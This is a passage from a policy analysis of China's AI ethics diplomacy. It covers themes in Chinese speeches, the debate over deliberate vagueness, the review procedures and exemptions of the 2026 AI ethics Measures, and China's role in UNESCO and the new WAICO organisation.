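Development is the theme most often paired with AI, and Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło stress this link. But Chinese diplomats talk about development in nearly every setting, so it would probably rank first regardless of the topic. Governance is more distinctive because it is a minor theme in the speeches as a whole yet accounts for almost 30% of the pairings with AI. Security is less common alongside AI than elsewhere, though this comparison is rough because the security theme includes military affairs and so is much broader than AI safety.

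The count cannot show whether ethics has become less prominent, because ethics was not one of the seven themes. A diplomat's call for ethical norms would probably have been counted under governance or society. The count could therefore hide emphasis on ethics like that in a statement the study quotes from September 2024, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi listed the aspects of AI governance for a UN audience and put "ethical values" first, ahead of security, standards and capacity-building. The count also combines two years of speeches, so it cannot show a change since 2023.

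### The dispute over ambiguity and national conditions

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude from the speeches that China is deliberately vague. Its diplomats repeat words such as "fairness" and "inclusiveness" without defining them, which attracts support from developing countries without committing China to any legal standard. The researchers call this "the deliberate use of normative ambiguity". They also find that the speeches avoid surveillance, data governance and enforcement, and regard these omissions as strategic.

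The vagueness is easier to confirm than the motive, because word counts can't show why a speaker chose the words, and the study contains no interviews or internal documents. The passages it quotes all come from 2024, many from Wang's speech in September and Fu's in December. The claim about data is also too strong if applied to China's written proposals. The capacity-building plan of September 2024 calls for cross-border data flows and privacy protection, and the Action Plan of 2025 has a whole point on data.

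The criticism is valid on surveillance, because none of the Chinese speeches and documents from 2023 to 2026 described above discusses how a government may use AI to watch its own citizens. The subject was already under discussion in July 2023, when, according to the United Nations record, the American delegate spoke directly after Zhang and said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people".

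Beijing has a serious answer to the charge that its principles are vague. Countries differ in wealth, law and culture, and most have no leading AI company. If a few rich states write detailed rules now, everyone else will have to live with standards they had no part in making and may be unable to afford. Fu told the Council in 2024 that China "firmly opposes" imposing such rules on others. Ma argued that all countries have the right to take part equally in decisions about AI, and Sun said that AI should not reflect the culture of only one country or region. On this view, countries should start with broad principles, since rules need the consent of those who will live under them. In June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning described the core purpose of China's efforts as building "consensus through dialogue", according to China Daily (2026).

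The UN's own record gives this answer some support. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. Any text that all member states can accept is likely to be general, whoever drafts it, so vague language at the UN is poor evidence of a specifically Chinese strategy.

Respect for national conditions does not explain why Chinese officials say so little about their own rules, though. Sun could have described China's ethics review to his audience in Xi'an without asking other countries to copy it. The Shanghai Declaration went further and recommended ethics review to all countries, while leaving each to design its own. Later officials could have used the same approach.

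In 2022 Chinese officials used the phrase "national conditions" to discuss the ethical rules that a country writes, but they have since also applied it to the AI products that a country chooses. In July 2026 China submitted a position paper on cyberspace to a UN body. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) states that countries have the right to choose AI technologies and products in light of their national conditions, and that nobody should force them to "take sides". *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (闫, 2026) reports that Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, had made the same point about products earlier that month. This argument is about who may sell AI to whom and has little to do with ethics. It will appeal to governments that want to buy from both China and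 the United States.

Outside opinion is divided, though mostly on grounds other than ethics. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that the 2023 Initiative was "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership", according to a press release from UN India. He called WAICO, the new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai, its "natural development". Guterres has reason to welcome a major power that wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and he praised China's engagement rather than any rule on ethics.

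The British think tank Chatham House was more doubtful about China's wider ambitions. Its *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a response to a 45-page Chinese white paper on global governance, asks whether Beijing will commit enough resources to match the white paper. The same question applies to the ethics action plan of July 2026. CADE reports that China's industry ministry has promised to work with international organisations to carry out the plan. The money and staff the ministry provides will be easier to measure than the sincerity of officials' speeches.

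## What China has done at home and in negotiations

With the 2026 Measures, China adopted detailed procedures for much of what it had recommended to other governments in 2022. It has done less in negotiations. It has agreed to a voluntary UNESCO text on AI ethics and founded an international organisation, WAICO, whose published aims include little about ethics.

### An AI project under the 2026 Measures

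Ten departments issued the Measures on 20 March 2026. They took effect that day, two weeks before the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced them. The Measures impose duties on universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline". They apply to AI research and development in China that may endanger human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The general review rules of 2023 still apply to anything the Measures leave out.

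SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the ten departments behind the Measures. One of the bodies behind the 2023 rules was military, but none of these ten is, so the Measures are poor evidence of how China's armed forces review AI.

When a private company wants to build a system that chooses which news and short videos its users see, for example, the project leader first applies to the company's own AI ethics committee. If the company has no committee, or its committee cannot adequately review the project, the company must use a service centre, an outside body that local authorities or ministries can set up to review other organisations' projects. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, funding, planned product and expected users. It also includes a risk assessment,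 an emergency plan and a written promise to follow the ethics rules.

The drafters narrowed the risk assessment before finalizing the Measures. The August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), would have required applicants to assess risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final Chinese text mentions only the expected application. A committee can still ask about misuse, but the change is unfortunate for a system that chooses people's news, where misuse may be the largest risk.

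The committee then chooses a review procedure. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. A news feed for a large audience would probably need the general procedure, in which at least five members meet, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

They examine six subjects:

- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
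- **Fairness:** how the developers chose the training data, and what they have done to prevent bias and "algorithmic exploitation".
- **Control:** whether the system can cope with unusual conditions, and whether users can intervene in its basic operation.
- **Transparency:** whether the company discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks.
- **Traceability:** whether logs record enough to follow the data, algorithms and models at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
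- **Privacy:** whether the company protects private data when it collects, stores and uses them.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) connects "algorithmic exploitation" with how apps that assign work treat drivers and food couriers. The new rules include a separate review item for privacy, which the 2025 draft lacked. They also add privacy to the general principles and remove respect for intellectual property.

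The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes and review it again. The Chinese phrase for the last option, 修改后再审, means a further review after the changes, so the applicant cannot just make them and start work. Geopolitechs translates the phrase as "approval after modification", which leaves out the second review. An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal, but only to the body that made it.

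Because the news feed could influence public opinion, the company must also apply for expert re-examination. The official list covers three kinds of project:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems able to influence public opinion, mobilise society or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

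A private company applies to its provincial authority, while a state-owned company under the central government applies to a ministry. The authority's expert panel checks whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable result, and replies within 30 days. As under the 2023 rules, the company's committee then makes the final decision and checks an approved project at least every six months.

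The authority may assign the re-examination to a service centre, but under the final Measures a centre may not re-examine a project it reviewed. The draft's article on service centres did not include this safeguard.

### The exemption in Article 26

The company might avoid the second review. Article 26 waives it for AI activities that already need registration, filing or approval, if those controls include ethical compliance. The article names algorithmic recommendation, generative AI and "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media).

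Recommendation systems like the company's already face such controls. The Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A full view of China's AI regulations") that providers must file a recommendation algorithm with the authorities and assess its security if it can influence public opinion or mobilise society. The re-examination list uses nearly the same test, so Article 26 could exempt many of the public-opinion systems that the list is meant to cover.

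According to Geopolitechs, companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. None of the Measures' 37 articles contains this requirement, so it would have to come from another rule. If the authority collects the proof without examining the ethics itself, the company's own committee will have made the only ethical assessment, and no outside panel will have checked it.

Ethics review begins when a company is planning its project, but the duty to file falls on service providers, and the company may not have a service yet. Article 26 does not specify whether the company can claim the exemption in advance or who decides whether it qualifies.

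*加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's official explanation of the Measures, presents Article 26 as a way to reduce the burden on companies. This is reasonable where another authority examines the same ethical questions. The 2023 rules had a similar exemption for licensed activities.

### How the Measures compare with the advice of 2022

Most of the procedure has a counterpart in the 2022 Position Paper, though the Measures are far more specific.

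| Subject | China's advice to governments in 2022 | The 2026 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Set up ethics review | A committee or service centre reviews the project, normally within 30 days |
| Tiered management | Treat AI differently according to risk and type | Simplified, general and emergency procedures, with re-examination for three kinds of project |
| Ethics throughout development | Require developers to consider ethics at every stage | Follow-up at least once a year, or every six months for listed projects |
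| Control, explainability and bias | Make these duties for developers | Included in the six review subjects |
| Public participation | Allow "meaningful participation" and a right to information | Encouraged in ethics education |
| Compensation | Arrange compensation | No provision |

The three high-risk categories determine only which projects need a second review. SESEC compares them with the risk-based approach of the European Union's AI Act, but points out that they do not formally classify AI systems.

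Public participation is the largest gap. The Measures mention it once, in an article about publicity and education, and committee members are experts. Users of the news feed would have no say in its review. They could report suspected violations through channels that the Measures require authorities and organisations to open, but this falls far short of the "meaningful participation" that China recommended to others. The lack of a rule on compensation matters less, since other Chinese laws cover compensation.

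### Ethics and political order

In its explanation, the ministry says the Measures are meant to keep technology a force for good, secure a minimum level of safety and support the "high-quality development" of industry. It names algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as growing risks. CSET's introduction to the 2025 draft adds a political purpose, describing the reviews as a way to confirm that AI does not endanger human lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

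Several parts of the final text support CSET's reading. Public order is one of the concerns that bring a project under the Measures, and the re-examination list includes systems that guide "social consciousness". Developers must also comply with China's constitution, which establishes the Party's leadership. But the Measures never mention the Party, and none of the six review subjects is about political order. CSET is probably right about one aim of the system, but its summary emphasizes that aim more than a committee following the six subjects would.

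The two accounts are compatible, because a second review of the company's news feed could protect both users from manipulation and the government from a system that spreads criticism of it. The Measures do not explain how experts should distinguish harmful influence on public opinion from legitimate debate.

### Who runs the system, and the evidence of enforcement

The Measures do not mention the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. They make the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for coordinating ethics supervision overall and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology responsible for AI ethics. The two ministries draw up the re-examination list with other departments, and the industry ministry leads on interpreting the Measures. The Committee may still advise the ministries, but a company could complete the procedure without dealing with it. This fits the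 Committee's reduced status since 2023.

The Measures have no penalties of their own, so investigators must rely on existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A purely ethical failure could therefore be hard to punish. If the company builds its news feed without a proper review but otherwise handles its data lawfully, an official would have to find a suitable penalty in another law.

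Much of the system was still being built in May 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry chose provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones to test the new arrangements. Their tasks included helping organisations set up committees, exploring whether to create service centres and refining provincial review rules. The ministry also wanted a national network to monitor ethical risks.

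The ministry's explanation and Xinhua's reports on the Measures and the pilot do not mention any rejected project or punished organisation. This omission is only weak evidence about enforcement, because the explanation and reports appeared within about two months of the Measures taking effect.

Organisations must register their committees and high-risk projects on a national platform and submit annual reports, but the Measures do not require them to publish decisions. The 2023 rules call for review systems and procedures to be made public, which would show how a committee is supposed to work. Readers would need other information to judge how well it works, such as how often it rejects projects and whether re-examination panels overturn its approvals.

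### Agreements with other governments

China's 2022 Position Paper called for an international agreement on AI ethics, although China and UNESCO's other member states had already adopted one, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 23 November 2021. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) describes the Recommendation as voluntary. China was therefore asking for something further, perhaps a stronger or broader agreement.

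China accepted the UNESCO text, but its influence on the text is less clear. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) records that the agency's director-general formed an expert group in March 2020, which worked on the draft online until early May. Yi Zeng's research centre contributed to UNESCO's work, which shows that Chinese experts took part, but not that the Chinese government shaped the wording.

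The Recommendation is more specific than China's own statements in opposing the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Inter Press Service points out that UNESCO's members nevertheless include countries known to use AI for such surveillance. The 2026 Measures mention neither practice. They are also aimed at research and development, so they would probably not require a police force to seek ethics review before using a finished system, although the system's developer might have needed a review.

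In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had sponsored. The resolution deals mainly with help for developing countries. It does not bind governments, and it is not the agreement on ethics that China had requested.

WAICO is a bigger commitment because it is a permanent organisation with a founding agreement. The Chinese government proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

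The official summary of the agreement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), does not mention ethics. It describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, takes a "people-centered" approach and promotes AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the founding members belong, lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions" among WAICO's objectives, alongside wider cooperation and better access to AI. Both accounts could be accurate, since the ministry's summary is short and RCC's list is second-hand, but neither mentions ethics review.

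WAICO also changes which institutions China works through in its diplomacy. The 2023 Initiative named no institution other than the UN, but China Economic Review, citing the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which suggests that he did not see WAICO as a rival to the UN.

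Some observers attribute WAICO to competition with the United States. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, quote George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who sees it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. Chen's explanation fits China's complaints about exclusive groups and technology restrictions, and would help explain why WAICO's aims emphasize access to AI more than ethics.

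Technical standards may be the most practical way for China's domestic ethics rules to reach other countries. RCC lists harmonising standards among WAICO's main functions, and the 2026 Measures call for international standards on AI ethics. The May pilot programme also calls for regions to turn their experience of ethics review into technical standards. If WAICO adopts these standards, its members could take on parts of the Chinese system without signing a separate agreement on ethics.
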